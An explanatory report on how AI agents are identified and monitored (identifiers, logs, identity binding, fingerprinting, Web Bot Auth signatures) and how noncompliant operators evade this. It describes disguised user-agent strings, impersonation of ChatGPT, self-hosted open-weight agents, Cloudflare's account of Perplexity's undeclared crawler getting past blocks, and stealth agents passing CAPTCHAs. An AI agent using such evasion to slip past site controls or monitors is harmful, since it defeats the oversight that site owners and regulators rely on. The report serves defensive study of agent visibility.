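# How noncompliant actors avoid AI agent identification, and what visibility still catches

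## What identifies an AI agent, and who has to cooperate

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as browsing, buying or running code, with little supervision. Agent identification refers to the technical and legal means that let others find out that an agent is acting, which agent it is, and who is responsible for it. Regulators want this information to investigate harm, banks and websites want it to decide whom to serve, and AI companies use it to catch abuse of their products.

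Most of these means depend on the cooperation of whoever runs an agent or sells access to one, who must attach accurate information and keep honest records. A noncompliant actor is a person or company that does not follow identification or logging rules, through carelessness, commercial interest or intent to harm. Such an actor can omit or falsify the information. What others can still see then depends a good deal on which companies the agent's actions pass through.

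### One purchase and the parties to it

Suppose a woman in Oslo wants to be in Lisbon by Friday for under 200 euros, and leaves the booking to an agent. She is the operator, the person or organisation that sets an agent running and gives it its goals. The research literature mostly calls her the "user". She types the request into her account with an AI company, the deployer, which runs the model or agent and serves it to operators through accounts. The deployer may not have trained the model itself. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell et al., 2024) gives the example of Microsoft, which deploys OpenAI's systems inside its own products, so OpenAI is the developer and Microsoft the deployer. A compute provider, typically a cloud company, owns and maintains the machines that do the computation, though a large deployer may own its machines. The agent then goes to a flight-booking website,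 compares fares, enters the passenger's name and pays. The website and the bank that handles the payment are both service providers, a term that covers any website, bank, platform or tool on which an agent acts.

By default, the deployer can see all of the agent's inputs and outputs, though it may decide not to store them. The website sees only the requests that reach it, not the instruction behind them. The bank sees a charge, and the compute provider sees that its machines are in use and can perhaps infer something from that.

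Suppose the operator had paid with a stolen card. The company running the website has a record of the fraudulent order but may not know that an agent placed it, let alone whose. The deployer knows which account gave the instruction but may never hear that anything went wrong. Attribution means establishing which operator is responsible for an agent's observed action, and here it requires combining the two companies' records, which neither can do alone. Attribution is harder still if the agent starts other agents, for example one to watch prices and another to fill in forms. Chan and colleagues noted in 2024 that the field had no methods for determining when an agent has created a sub-agent.

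### Identifiers, monitoring and logs

Chan and colleagues use "visibility" to mean information about where, why, how and by whom agents are used. They assess three kinds of measures that would increase it and ask for more study of all three before anyone makes them compulsory.

An agent identifier is information that accompanies an agent's actions and shows that an agent is involved or, in stronger forms, which one. In the Lisbon case, it could be a line in the header of the request that the deployer's system sends to the booking site. An image would need a watermark instead, which adversarial users may find easy to remove. An identifier's designer has to decide which actions carry it (every page view, or only the payment), who can read it, and how specific it is. A notice that some agent is involved is enough for a disclosure law or for statistics on how much agents buy, but a bank with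 a complaint about a particular agent needs a unique identifier, probably backed by cryptography to show where the agent came from.

An identifier can also link to an agent card, which holds optional information about the underlying model, such as test results and earlier incidents, and about the agent itself, including its tools, goal, permissions and operator. Chan and colleagues imagine a regulator who receives reports of an agent engaged in financial scams. If the transactions carry an identifier, the regulator can use it to find the card and ask the deployer to investigate or shut the agent down. This works only if the card is accurate, and in a scam some of the people who supply its contents have a reason to falsify them. A full card is also intrusive, so riskier activities should probably require more information.

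Real-time monitoring means checking an agent's activity as it happens, mostly with automated tools, and stepping in when something looks wrong. The deployer can monitor everything its agents do, while a service provider can monitor only the traffic it receives. Monitoring doesn't require keeping records, just as a messaging app can delete abusive messages as soon as a filter catches them without storing anyone's chats. But it catches only what software can recognise immediately, such as an agent using a forbidden tool, leaking sensitive data or exceeding a usage cap. If several thousand agents each buy a seat at once, they might overload the booking system even though each purchase looks normal. To notice this in time, a monitor has to combine information about many agents, and identifiers help it do so. When a monitor flags something, the deployer can pause the action until the operator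 confirms it, much as banks suspend an account when they suspect fraud.

An activity log is a record of an agent's inputs and outputs that a deployer or service provider keeps. Investigators need logs to trace a harm back to somebody's choices. Chan and colleagues think logs may have to be kept for a significant time after an agent stops running, because harm can surface much later and an operator may start a second agent with the first one's memory. Business customers often want short retention or none. When the paper came out, some cloud companies were already offering them language models under no-logging terms, subject to monitoring for abuse. Under its version of these terms, Google kept logs for 72 hours.

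### Tying an agent to a person

An agent's identifier may not lead to anyone a court could summon. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) covers this gap as part of a wider argument for building systems around agents. Much safety research tries to improve the agent itself, which is like training drivers. The paper is about the equivalent of traffic lights and speed cameras, which roads also need.

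Identity binding links an agent or its actions to an authenticated legal person, without necessarily making that person's name public. Someone has to authenticate the operator, for instance against an identity document, and someone has to link the result to the agent or its actions. Number plates work roughly like this, since anyone can read the plate but connecting it to a person requires the registry. For agents, a trusted custodian could hold the names and release them for legal action, as internet providers can share subscriber details in a criminal investigation. An airline that takes a booking from an agent might learn only that some real person is behind it.

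Part of this already happens, since banks have to check who their customers are, so a payment from a bank account can be traced to somebody. Many other services identify users only by pseudonymous accounts, and one person can open many of them. Chan and colleagues cite someone who defrauded Spotify of millions of dollars by generating synthetic music and streaming it through fake accounts. They found no comparable authentication system for two agents that deal directly with each other.

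Certification gives assurance about the agent itself. A certificate could cover which tools an agent can reach, how much autonomy its operator has authorised, or how it handles confidential data. The people who rely on it need a way to verify the claim and confirm that it belongs to the agent they are dealing with, and the issuer needs a way to revoke it. Some claims cannot currently be verified, such as that an agent will never break a given safety rule. Certifiers can also fail to do their job. One example in the infrastructure paper is TrustArc, formerly TRUSTe, which certified the privacy practices of websites and often carried out no checks. There is evidence that websites with its seal were significantly less trustworthy than those without it, which makes sense if a seal that is easy to get appeals most to those who could not earn trust otherwise.

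*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving an identifier to each instance, which is roughly one operator's session with one AI system. Two sessions with the same model can behave quite differently, because of their instructions or because an attacker has hijacked one of them, so a complaint that names only "GPT-4" doesn't identify which instance misbehaved. The proposed ID works like an aircraft's tail number, which picks out a single plane and leads to its maintenance history. It holds a unique identifier together with attributes of the instance, such as earlier incidents or the instances it has created. If someone runs an influence campaign in which one agent starts a separate agent for each target, links between their IDs would let an investigator trace them back to the original agent.

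Existing credentials do not go this far. A credential is a key, token or certificate that a system accepts as proof of identity or permission. A token for a hotel-booking service usually identifies a user or a device, and only at that service. An AI system's name in a request does not prove that the system sent it, since anyone can copy the name. A recipient can rely on an ID only if it arrives unaltered, comes from its stated author and belongs to the instance that presents it. Cryptography can help with all three. For example, an agent can sign its requests, and the recipient can check the signature against a published key, but the signature does not show whether the author is trustworthy.

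Side by side, the measures need cooperation from different people:

| Measure | Who creates the information | Who sees it | Whose cooperation it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent identifier, with optional agent card | Deployer, with help from the developer; operator for some of the card | Service providers; other agents or regulators if the design allows | Deployer to attach it; whoever supplies the card's contents to be truthful |
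| Real-time monitoring | Deployer for all activity; service provider for its own traffic | Whoever does the monitoring, and authorities if that party alerts them | Deployer or service provider |
| Activity logs | Deployer and service provider, each for what it sees | The company that keeps the log; investigators who obtain access | Both companies, to keep logs and to share them |
| Identity binding | Whoever authenticates the operator, such as a bank, platform or deployer | A custodian or authorities; others perhaps only learn that a real person exists | Operator to give a true identity; authenticating party to check it |
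| Certification | Auditor, deployer or operator | Anyone who deals with the agent | Certifier to do real checks; deployer or operator to allow them |
| Instance ID | Deployer, in the main proposal | Service providers, the operator and other instances; auditors and regulators indirectly | Deployer to issue it; service providers to recognise it |

The deployer appears in every row. Chan and colleagues focused their 2024 analysis on deployers because deployers can already see an agent's inputs and outputs. They acknowledged that deployers would not account for all agents, but expected them to account for a substantial fraction, since the most capable models were available only through deployers and using a deployer is more convenient than running a model oneself.

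Standards for identifying AI agents are unfinished. NIST, the US standards institute, published ten design tenets for agent identity on 27 October 2026. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet them, and it has yet to publish its practice guide. In *AI Identity*, Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) found that authentication was the most mature part of the field and that no single standard covered the whole life of an agent's identity.

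### Visibility as an alternative to caps

The main reason for a government to try visibility before capping what agents may do is that it is hard to write a sensible cap without knowing which uses do harm. A cap might, for example, forbid payments above a set amount or running for more than a day without a human's approval. Tests before release do not settle which uses do harm, because operators later give agents new tools and instructions. Chan and colleagues describe an agent that a company uses over a long period to screen, interview and hire staff. Bias in its choices might become apparent only when someone examines hiring across many companies that use such agents. Caps also block harmless uses. A ban on purchases would stop a woman booking her flight as well as a card thief, whereas identification leaves her free to book and helps investigators trace the thief. Identification also allows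 restrictions short of a ban. Chan and colleagues suggest in their paper on IDs that payment interfaces could slow down agents without an ID while still serving them.

This argument is persuasive for harms that someone can put right afterwards, but much less so for an agent that helps design a pathogen, where learning the operator's name a month later does little good. According to the visibility paper, the people harmed may have no power to intervene even with a comprehensive understanding of what agents do. Keeping records of agents' actions also reduces everyone else's privacy, since those records largely show what the operators wanted.

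Usage caps do not solve the problem of noncompliance, though, because somebody has to see an agent to hold it to a cap. Chan and colleagues consider usage caps among the rules that real-time monitoring is best suited to enforce, so an operator who hides an agent escapes both the monitoring and the cap.

Much therefore depends on coverage, the share of agents that the measures reach. Some tools work without it, such as a mechanism for undoing an agent's mistakes, which is useful to the first company that installs it. But agent IDs, as Chan and colleagues observe, help only if other parties can recognise them. Even high coverage may miss the agents that matter for a given purpose. If nine in ten agents carry an honest identifier, that is enough to estimate how much of the travel trade goes through agents, but it may be of almost no use for catching card thieves, whose agents will mostly be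 in the remaining tenth. The identified agents do help indirectly, because a bank can more reasonably refuse unidentified agents once most honest ones identify themselves. The visibility paper defends voluntary standards in a similar way, arguing that they might give no view of malicious use but that experience with them could inform later law.

### Four kinds of noncompliant actor

The remaining tenth is a mixed group, and its members break different assumptions and leave different evidence behind.

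Careless operators are probably the most numerous noncompliant actors. They mean no harm, and they give an agent their own password because that is the quickest way to get it working. NIST's August 2026 post *Back to the Future* describes this as already common for both personal and workplace accounts. The service provider assumes that whoever presents a credential is its owner, so it mistakes the agent for the customer. Organisations do much the same. According to figures cited by Otsuka and colleagues, 45.6% of organisations run agents on shared API keys (strings that let any software holding them use a service), while only 21.9% treat agents as separate identities. Careless operators are seldom hard to find, since a personal account usually leads to its owner. It is harder to show afterwards whether the person or the agent acted and, with a shared key, which agent it was. NIST expects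 consumers to keep sharing credentials until the secure way is also the easy way. That seems right, and threats of punishment would do little to change it.

A company may deliberately hide its agents for commercial reasons. It may use them to collect a competitor's prices from a website that would block them, or sell their work as that of its staff. Chan and colleagues mention evidence that contractors on Upwork, a marketplace for freelance work, use AI systems, and some clients would presumably pay less if they knew. Identification schemes tend to assume that agents get better treatment when they are identified. Where identification leads to refusal or a lower price, a company will be tempted to pass its agents off as people. But auditors and courts can reach such a company because it has a registered address, employees and contracts, and a website may recognize its agents because they work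 faster than a person could.

Criminals can use a false or stolen name to open an account for a hosted model, which a deployer runs for its customers, so the deployer can't assume that the name on an account belongs to its user. But every instruction they give still passes through the deployer's systems. The deployer can monitor it, log it and close the account, even if it never finds out who was behind it. It may not recognise the crime, though, particularly when each request looks harmless on its own.

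Well-resourced groups can avoid deployers altogether by running their own agents. They can build a self-hosted agent on an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run on suitable hardware, so no deployer sees the agent's inputs and outputs. Chan and colleagues warned in 2024 that a malicious actor could do this to avoid detection by the authorities. Most of the table doesn't cover this case, because it is based on the assumption that a deployer exists. Service providers still see the agent's requests when it acts on their services, and a compute provider can notice a group renting large amounts of computing power. If the group owns its hardware, the requests may be the only evidence left. Hobbyists and companies with confidential data also self-host, so the absence of a deployer says little about intent. Ordinary criminals who lose an account with a deployer can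 also switch to an open-weight model, though it is less convenient and perhaps less capable.

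## Agents that hide what they are or claim to be something else

A request to a website normally includes a user-agent string, a short text that names the software sending the request. Chrome on a Mac sends a string that mentions Chrome and the Macintosh, and the program that fetches web pages for ChatGPT sends one that contains "ChatGPT-User". Many websites still rely on this string, although it is the weakest agent identifier in use because the sender writes it and nobody authenticates it.

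One reason is robots.txt, a file in which a site's owner lists the pages that crawlers (programs that fetch pages automatically) should not fetch. The file refers to crawlers by the names in their user-agent strings, and compliance is voluntary. An owner who wants to keep out one company's crawler depends on that company to send the right name and to obey the rule. A firewall can block requests that carry the name, whether or not the crawler obeys robots.txt, but the owner still depends on the company to send it.

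### Silence, disguise and impersonation

An agent can go unidentified without anyone lying. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) explains that many browsing agents work inside a browser that shares its code with Google Chrome, so they send the same generic user-agent string as a person's browser. If the agent runs on the operator's own computer, its requests also come from the operator's home connection. In the Lisbon example, the booking site would then see requests that look as if the woman in Oslo were making them herself. The string names the browser correctly but doesn't indicate that a program is controlling it.

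A company can also give its program a browser's user-agent string to pass it off as a person. An agent that doesn't identify itself but isn't meant to deceive may send the same string, so nobody can infer intent from the string. The evidence of disguise is that a site turns away a declared crawler and an undeclared visitor then collects the same pages.

Some software impersonates a well-known agent, such as ChatGPT's, by sending that agent's name to the sites it visits. The impersonator is often a scraper, which copies a site's content in bulk. Sites have some reason to treat well-known agents well, since they may bring customers, and according to DataDome's *The AI Agent Identity Crisis*, these agents often get lighter scrutiny and looser limits on traffic. DataDome sells protection against bots, so it has an interest in making the problem look large, but the incentive it describes is plausible.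 An impersonator relies on sites trusting the name it sends, but a site can check whether the software really comes from the company it claims.

### Checking a claimed name

OpenAI publishes the IP addresses from which ChatGPT-User sends its requests. When a request uses that name, a site can check its address against the list. If the address isn't listed, either the claim is false or the list is out of date. A site can also do a reverse DNS lookup to find the host name for the address and see whether it belongs to the company. An address is harder to fake than a name because the site sends the page to that address, so a sender who gave a false one wouldn't receive it. Some companies now also sign their requests cryptographically.

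These checks have gaps even for honest agents. DataDome found that some companies leave their address lists incomplete or stop maintaining them. An agent on the operator's own computer uses the operator's address, which no company could put on a list, and an agent on shared infrastructure may share addresses with other customers' software. DataDome estimates that 80% of AI agents use none of the verifiable methods, though it doesn't say how many agents it examined or whether it weighted them by traffic.

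Checking an address list can expose a false claim to be ChatGPT, but it can't expose an agent that identifies itself as an ordinary browser, because people use ordinary browsers from every kind of address. Passing the check also shows only that a request came from the company's machines, and somebody else may have given the instruction. DataDome reports that attackers used ChatGPT's infrastructure for an SQL injection (an attempt to slip database commands into a website's input) and Meta's crawler to scan for vulnerabilities.

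DataDome's *The AI Traffic Report* (2026) gives some idea of how common impersonation is. The company's network handled 7.9 billion AI agent requests in January and February 2026. DataDome counted 16.4 million requests that falsely used the name of Meta-externalagent, which collects training data for Meta, and 7.9 million that falsely used ChatGPT-User. Together, these equal about 0.3% of the total. PerplexityBot had the highest rate of impersonation, with nearly 2.4% of the requests under its name fraudulent. DataDome does not explain how it recognised the false requests, and its count leaves out agents that gave a browser's name.

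DataDome also sent a request with a false ChatGPT string to 698,214 websites. Of these, 79.7% let it through and 17.8% stopped it. This is not enough to support DataDome's conclusion that nearly 80% of websites can't tell a real agent from an attacker. A public website that serves anybody has no reason to check who is asking, and a site that stopped the request may block genuine ChatGPT requests too. To measure verification, DataDome would have needed to send genuine ChatGPT requests to the same sites and compare the results.

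*Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work by Li and others that uncovered large-scale bot activity under browser names. The bots' connections did not match the browsers named in their user-agent strings. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues, 2026) cites a large study in which some crawlers for language models selectively ignored robots.txt and sent false user-agent strings. Fayolle and colleagues themselves found an agent whose headers gave an older browser version than the browser reported to a script on the page.

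### Cloudflare's test of Perplexity

In August 2025 Cloudflare accused Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine, of disguising its crawler. Cloudflare provides hosting and security services to 22.7% of websites (as of May 2026, by a count that Fayolle and colleagues cite), so it sees traffic that no single site could. According to Cloudflare's *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives* (2025), some customers had disallowed Perplexity in robots.txt and blocked both of its declared crawlers with firewall rules, but Perplexity could still access their content. Cloudflare confirmed that the blocks were stopping the declared crawlers, then set up its own test.

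Cloudflare bought several new domains that no search engine had indexed and that nobody could have found through a link. Each had a robots.txt file that disallowed all bots and firewall rules that blocked Perplexity's known crawlers. When Cloudflare asked Perplexity about these domains, it got detailed answers about their content. Cloudflare also observed requests from addresses outside Perplexity's published range, with a generic user-agent string for Chrome on a Mac. It attributed 3 to 6 million requests a day across its network to this undeclared crawler, compared with 20 to 25 million from the declared Perplexity-User, and saw the behaviour on tens of thousands of domains.

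When Cloudflare successfully blocked the undeclared crawler, Perplexity's answers became less specific and seemed to draw on other websites, which connects the hidden visits to Perplexity's product. When Cloudflare ran the same test on ChatGPT, ChatGPT-User fetched the robots.txt file and stopped. It also stopped when Cloudflare replaced the robots.txt rule with a block page. No undeclared visitor followed in either case.

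Perplexity rejected the accusation, saying that user-driven agents act only when a person makes a specific request and fetch only the content needed to fulfil it. It also said that Cloudflare had wrongly attributed to it 3 to 6 million unrelated daily requests from BrowserBase, a cloud browser service for AI agents that Perplexity uses only occasionally.

The second part of this reply is a serious objection to the traffic figure. Cloudflare says it recognised the crawler with machine learning and network signals, but it did not publish enough for outsiders to repeat the attribution. If those signals belong to a browser service with many customers, the count would include all of those customers' requests. The objection is much weaker against the test on the new domains. Hardly anyone else had a reason to visit them, and Perplexity's answers described their content, so something must have fetched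 the pages on Perplexity's behalf. Occasional use of BrowserBase would fit both sides' evidence, since Perplexity could have fetched the test pages that way while most of the 3 to 6 million requests came from other companies. The evidence for undeclared fetching is therefore good, but the amount of it remains in dispute.

The point about user-driven agents concerns robots.txt more than identification, because a program that acts for a person can still give its own name. ChatGPT-User does, and Perplexity-User usually does. It is fair to ask whether rules for crawlers should bind a program that fetches one page because a person asked about it, and Amazon has since sued Perplexity over what its shopping agent may do.

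Cloudflare has commercial interests here too. It sells bot detection and offers websites a way to charge AI companies for crawling, which works only if it can tell who is crawling. After the test, it removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots and added rules that block the undeclared crawler, including for non-paying customers. It expected the crawler's behaviour to change as soon as the post appeared. Cloudflare also states that its system scored all the undeclared crawling it observed as automated, but it would not have observed any crawling that the system mistook for human visits.

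### Detection without a declaration

To recognise an undeclared crawler, a site needs its fingerprint, a combination of incidental details that differ from one piece of software to another. The server sees the visitor's address, which may belong to a data centre or a home connection. It also sees which encryption methods the visitor's software lists as supported when it opens an encrypted connection (the TLS handshake), what order each request's headers come in, and whether they contradict one another. Once the page has loaded, a script on it can read browser details such as the screen size, installed fonts and number of processor cores. It can also record how the visitor types, scrolls, moves the pointer and pauses between actions.

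Three studies from 2026 compared these layers. Fayolle and colleagues set up test websites behind a range of defences and recorded 1,383 visits by human users, six AI agents and six older kinds of bot. They examined only the technical details that a single visit reveals, not behaviour. Kang and colleagues sent six agents through seven test pages, 30 times each. The pages included a form with a decoy button, a panel whose button appears only when the pointer rests on it, and a quiz whose visible answers did not match the labels in the underlying code. They compared the agents with 30 people and three conventional crawlers. Wang and colleagues had seven agents book a flight, shop or take part in a forum, in 1,000 trials each, and had 56 undergraduates do the same tasks.

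Each group trained a classifier, a program that learns from labelled visits which details go with which visitor, and tested it on visits not used in training. Two groups report accuracy, the share of visits that the classifier labelled correctly. Wang and colleagues' main measure is the F1 score, which combines precision (P), the share of visits assigned to an agent that really are that agent's, with recall (R), the share of the agent's visits that the classifier finds. F1 = 2PR / (P + R), so a score of 1 means no errors of either type.

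| Layer | Fayolle and colleagues (accuracy) | Kang and colleagues (accuracy) | Wang and colleagues (F1, humans included) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network address | 0.596 | not separate | not tested |
| TLS handshake | 0.454 | 0.767 | not tested |
| Request headers | part of browser details | 0.820 | not tested |
| Timing of requests | not tested | 0.857 | not tested |
| Browser details | 0.931 | not tested | 0.822 |
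| Behaviour on the page | not tested | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| All layers in the study | 0.993 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The columns are not directly comparable, because each group chose its own agents and tasks, but the network layers do worst in both studies that tested them. An agent on the operator's own computer shares her IP address and often her browser's encryption software. Agents in the cloud stand out more because they all run on similar machines. Fayolle and colleagues could identify ChatGPT Agent, which runs on OpenAI's servers, from its handshake alone without error. But in Kang and colleagues' data, the agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had almost identical network traces, and the classifier never correctly identified Google's from its handshake or its headers.

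Browser details help more, but they partly describe the computer. Wang and colleagues found that three different agents produced identical browser fingerprints when they ran on the same Mac. Behaviour distinguished the agents from people and from each other. People typed more slowly and much less evenly than any of the seven agents. They also moved the pointer across the screen, while the agents' pointers appeared wherever they clicked. Some agents pasted text into a form while others entered it key by key, and some scrolled straight to a button that others found in stages.

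Behaviour takes time to observe, though, and the visitor is using the site in the meantime. The classifier that Wang and colleagues trained on behaviour alone kept improving for about three minutes, by which time the agents had typically finished a whole task. With browser details added, it levelled off after about one minute. Kang and colleagues got an F1 score of just over 0.6 after three requests. A shop may have enough time to check a visitor before payment, but a publisher probably doesn't have enough to protect a single article.

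Attempts at disguise can leave evidence. When Fayolle and colleagues repeated their visits with agents in modes that the makers advertise as stealthy, the agents were often easier to detect because the altered details no longer matched each other. Disguise can still work, however. Two of the six agents got past every defence on the test sites, including CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to tell people from software. The researchers could tell these agents apart only afterwards.

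Wang and colleagues found a similar gap when they switched on Cloudflare's free controls against AI bots. The controls fully blocked only one of the seven agents, Manus, and the other six completed their tasks. Manus is on Cloudflare's list of verified bots, so the controls probably caught it because it identified itself. Their own classifier detected all seven, but the comparison is biased in its favor because they had trained it on the same agents and did not test Cloudflare's more elaborate paid detection.

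### Agents the classifier has never seen

A noncompliant actor can use an agent that is not among the half-dozen products in a classifier's training set. Wang and colleagues state that they did not design their classifier to identify such agents. Kang and colleagues did not test whether theirs still worked on later versions of the same agents, and Fayolle and colleagues acknowledge that other or future agents may behave differently. Near-perfect scores on familiar agents therefore show that the fingerprints exist, but are weak evidence of how well a website could identify a new agent.

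In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) tested unfamiliar agents. They assumed the site had already identified a visitor as an agent, and tried to determine which of 14 language models was behind it. Every model did the same tasks on Wikipedia and Amazon through the same harness, the software that lets a model see and operate a browser. Their classifier used clicks, scrolling, keystrokes and pauses. Its F1 scores ranged from 0.45 for the least recognisable model in the worst case to 0.96 for the most recognisable in the best case. Guessing would have scored about 0.07.

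They then left one model at a time out of the training data and measured how well the classifier could flag its visits as unknown. Their measure, the AUROC, is the probability that the classifier rates a random visit by the unknown model as less familiar than a random visit by a known one, so 0.5 is chance. Most models scored above 0.60, and the best, GPT-5.4, reached 0.84 on one set of tasks. Seed-2.0-Lite had the highest score when the classifier was trained on it, but when it was left out, its AUROC fell below 0.5 on three of the four sets and to 0.38 on one of them. On those three sets, the classifier usually rated its visits as more familiar than those of the models it knew.

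Identifying an agent depends on its harness as much as its model. When Lugoloobi and colleagues trained a classifier on one harness and tested it on another, it did little better than chance. Training on both brought the score back to between 0.74 and 0.81. They suggest that a site could collect visits that match no known agent and add them to its training data later, since retraining takes seconds. This seems workable for a new commercial product, which anyone can install and record, but it is harder for a private agent, because outsiders can't produce labelled examples of it.

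None of these studies directly tests whether a detector trained on known agents can distinguish a new agent from a person. Wang and colleagues think some of the differences they found may carry over to new agents. That is reasonable for current agents, since all seven moved the pointer in the same inhuman way, but the researchers also expect future agents to behave more like people. Even known agents became harder to recognise when the task changed. When the researchers trained the classifier on two tasks and tested it on the third, the F1 score for behaviour alone fell from 0.999 to between 0.63 and 0.80. Adding browser details recovered most of the loss, bringing the scores to between 0.93 and 0.97.

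The data on human users is also limited. All 30 participants in the study by Kang and colleagues used the researchers' laptop, so some of the network-level traits that the classifier associated with people may have been traits of that laptop. Fayolle and colleagues collected their human visits from two Linux machines. Wang and colleagues had undergraduates use their own computers, which is better, but undergraduates are a narrow group. Someone who fills in forms with a password manager or browses with assistive software might look much more like an agent than those students did.

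A perfect score on 30 people is also weak evidence of a low error rate. A detector that wrongly flags one person in twenty would still make no mistakes on 30 people about one time in five, and on a busy site it would wrongly flag a very large number of customers.

Deliberate imitation remains mostly untested. Kang and colleagues argue that it would be difficult, because an imitator has to get several layers right at once, but they left the experiment to future work and concede that they could not identify an agent that mimicked a person perfectly. When Lugoloobi and colleagues altered their agents' behaviour, the existing classifier became much less accurate. Retraining on the altered visits restored most of its accuracy, but the researchers knew which visits those were, and a website would not know this unless the operator disclosed it.

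### From a product to its operator

Even a flawless fingerprint identifies only software. Lugoloobi and colleagues recognise a particular model in a particular harness, and everyone who uses that pair has the same fingerprint. Claude for Chrome, which Wang and colleagues tested, has about six million users by their figures, so a shop that recognises it learns very little about who sent it. If the software is open source, there may be no company with a list of users to ask. The argument over BrowserBase involves the same problem at the company level, since a fingerprint can trace a request to a service that many customers share without showing which customer sent it.

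Browser details partly describe the machine, so a site can sometimes use them to link several visits to one computer. This helps an investigator tell one persistent visitor from many separate ones. To link the computer to a named person, the investigator needs an account, a payment or an internet provider's subscriber record.

Detection also creates a risk for honest operators. Lugoloobi and colleagues present their result mainly as a security problem, because a hostile website that knows which model is visiting can choose attacks known to work on it. An honest shop owner and a malicious one can run the same script, and the operator can't tell which of them is watching.

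Investigators outside both the website and the deployer see even less. For *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 experts in fields such as AI security and open-source intelligence (investigation using publicly available information). They studied AI systems that operate outside human control, but an operator who wants to stay hidden poses some of the same practical difficulties. They concluded that open-source methods can reveal anomalies but cannot, on their own, detect such systems in real time or with high confidence. Many of the most informative records, such as a provider's internal logs of requests to its models, are not public.

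The interviewees had more confidence in network traffic to the companies that run advanced models than in any other signal, because an agent that uses a hosted model has to contact one of those companies at every step of its reasoning. Cloud companies and model providers can see this traffic, but websites can't. Bollinger and colleagues observe that these companies are not the organisations now watching for AI risks. They also found that outsiders can see less as agents move from the cloud to an operator's own machines.

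Timing was among the most useful signals in the fingerprinting study by Lugoloobi and colleagues, but the interview study by Bollinger and colleagues rates activity at an inhuman pace as having low value for detection because it is easily mimicked. The difference probably comes from the agents each group had in mind. The fingerprinting researchers mostly measured agents as their makers ship them, and few of those makers had tried hard to make them act like people. Timing should therefore work well against careless operators and most commercial products, but rather badly against someone who has studied how detection works.

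A website that detects an agent can slow it down or block it, but the website usually also needs the deployer's records to find the operator.

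## Signed identities and stolen, borrowed or mass-produced credentials

Anyone can copy a user-agent string, but making a cryptographic signature requires a secret key. A website can check the signature even if it has never dealt with the agent's maker. AI companies and security firms have begun to use a signature scheme called Web Bot Auth for agents' requests. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) sets out its current draft.

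### A signed request, step by step

Suppose the deployer of the agent that books the flight to Lisbon has adopted Web Bot Auth.

1. The deployer creates a key pair. The private key makes signatures, and the deployer keeps it secret. The public key can check those signatures but cannot make them.
2. The deployer publishes the public key in a directory, a short file at a fixed address on its own domain. Anyone who fetches the file does so over an encrypted connection that authenticates the domain, and so knows which domain the key came from.
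3. When the agent asks the booking site for a list of fares, its software signs certain parts of the request. At a minimum, these are the name of the site, the address of the directory, and the times at which the signature starts and stops being valid. The request carries the signature and a list of the parts it covers.
4. The booking site fetches the directory, or uses a copy it has stored, picks out the right key and checks the signature. The check fails if anyone has changed a signed part or if the signature has expired.

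Sometimes the site can't complete the check, for instance because the directory is offline. Meunier and Major advise sites to record such a request as unverified rather than invalid, and to treat that status as one signal among others.

If a signature covers only the site's name, anyone who observes it can reuse it on any page or form on that site until it expires. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures last no more than 24 hours. An agent can also sign the page's address and a digest (a short code computed from the content) of whatever it submits, such as the passenger's name. Meunier and Major leave the digest optional because most automated traffic only fetches pages, and requiring one would force agents that send submissions piece by piece to hold the whole submission in memory first.

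Requests normally travel encrypted, so the parties that can most easily copy a signature are those that handle the request on its way, such as a proxy that receives traffic for the site. In October 2025, Cloudflare engineer Patton (2025) told the web's standards community that he and a colleague feared the mechanism might not be secure enough for this use. They proposed tying each signature to the encrypted connection that carries it, which would make a copy useless on any other connection. The current draft works only within the request itself, so a signature stays valid when a proxy forwards the request over a second connection, but a copied signature can also be used on another connection.

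### What a valid signature proves

According to Meunier and Major, a valid signature proves only that the holder of a key published at the given address signed the covered parts of the request. It does not show who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign, or whether anyone authorised the request.

In the Lisbon case, the booking site learns which company's key signed the request but nothing about the woman in Oslo. This is deliberate, as Meunier and Major advise against keys that belong to individual people because every site could use such a key to track its owner. A card thief who books through the same deployer gets the same valid signature as the woman, and only the deployer's account records distinguish the two.

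A signature also does not show that the company behind the key is reputable. Anyone can register a domain and publish a key on it, and an operator whose agent gets a bad reputation can abandon that domain and register another. Meunier and Major acknowledge this and do not try to prevent it, since they designed the protocol for honest clients that want sites to recognise them across visits.

A signed agent identity doesn't prove that an AI model is involved. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) points out that a simple script can use an authenticated agent identity, just as a program can log in with a person's password, and argues for a separate check that a model is involved. This matters less to a shop than to a service that deals only with agents.

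A site can also identify the wrong company if it stores public keys without noting which address published each one. A sender could sign with its own key but give another company's address, and the site would verify the signature and record that other company. The company could not detect the mistake, because the site would never fetch the company's directory. Meunier and Major therefore require sites to look up the address and the key as a pair.

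### The state of the standard

Web Bot Auth is still a draft. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has a working group on it. Patton described the group as newly formed in October 2025. According to the blog post *web-bot-auth*, the group was due to submit its specifications for approval by 30 April 2026. On 1 September 2026, the group published the version by Meunier and Major as a working document, which will expire in March 2027 unless the group replaces or approves it.

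Companies that check signatures have adopted them faster than companies that make agents. Akamai, which delivers and protects websites for other businesses, verifies signatures for its customers and lets them choose whether to admit, challenge, delay or block each verified bot. The blog post describing this service also lists Cloudflare, Amazon's web firewall and the hosting company Vercel as doing similar checks. But *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of what developers document about their products, found that only one of the 30 agents it covered, ChatGPT Agent, signed its requests. For 21 of the 30, it found no documentation that they disclose by default that they are AI.

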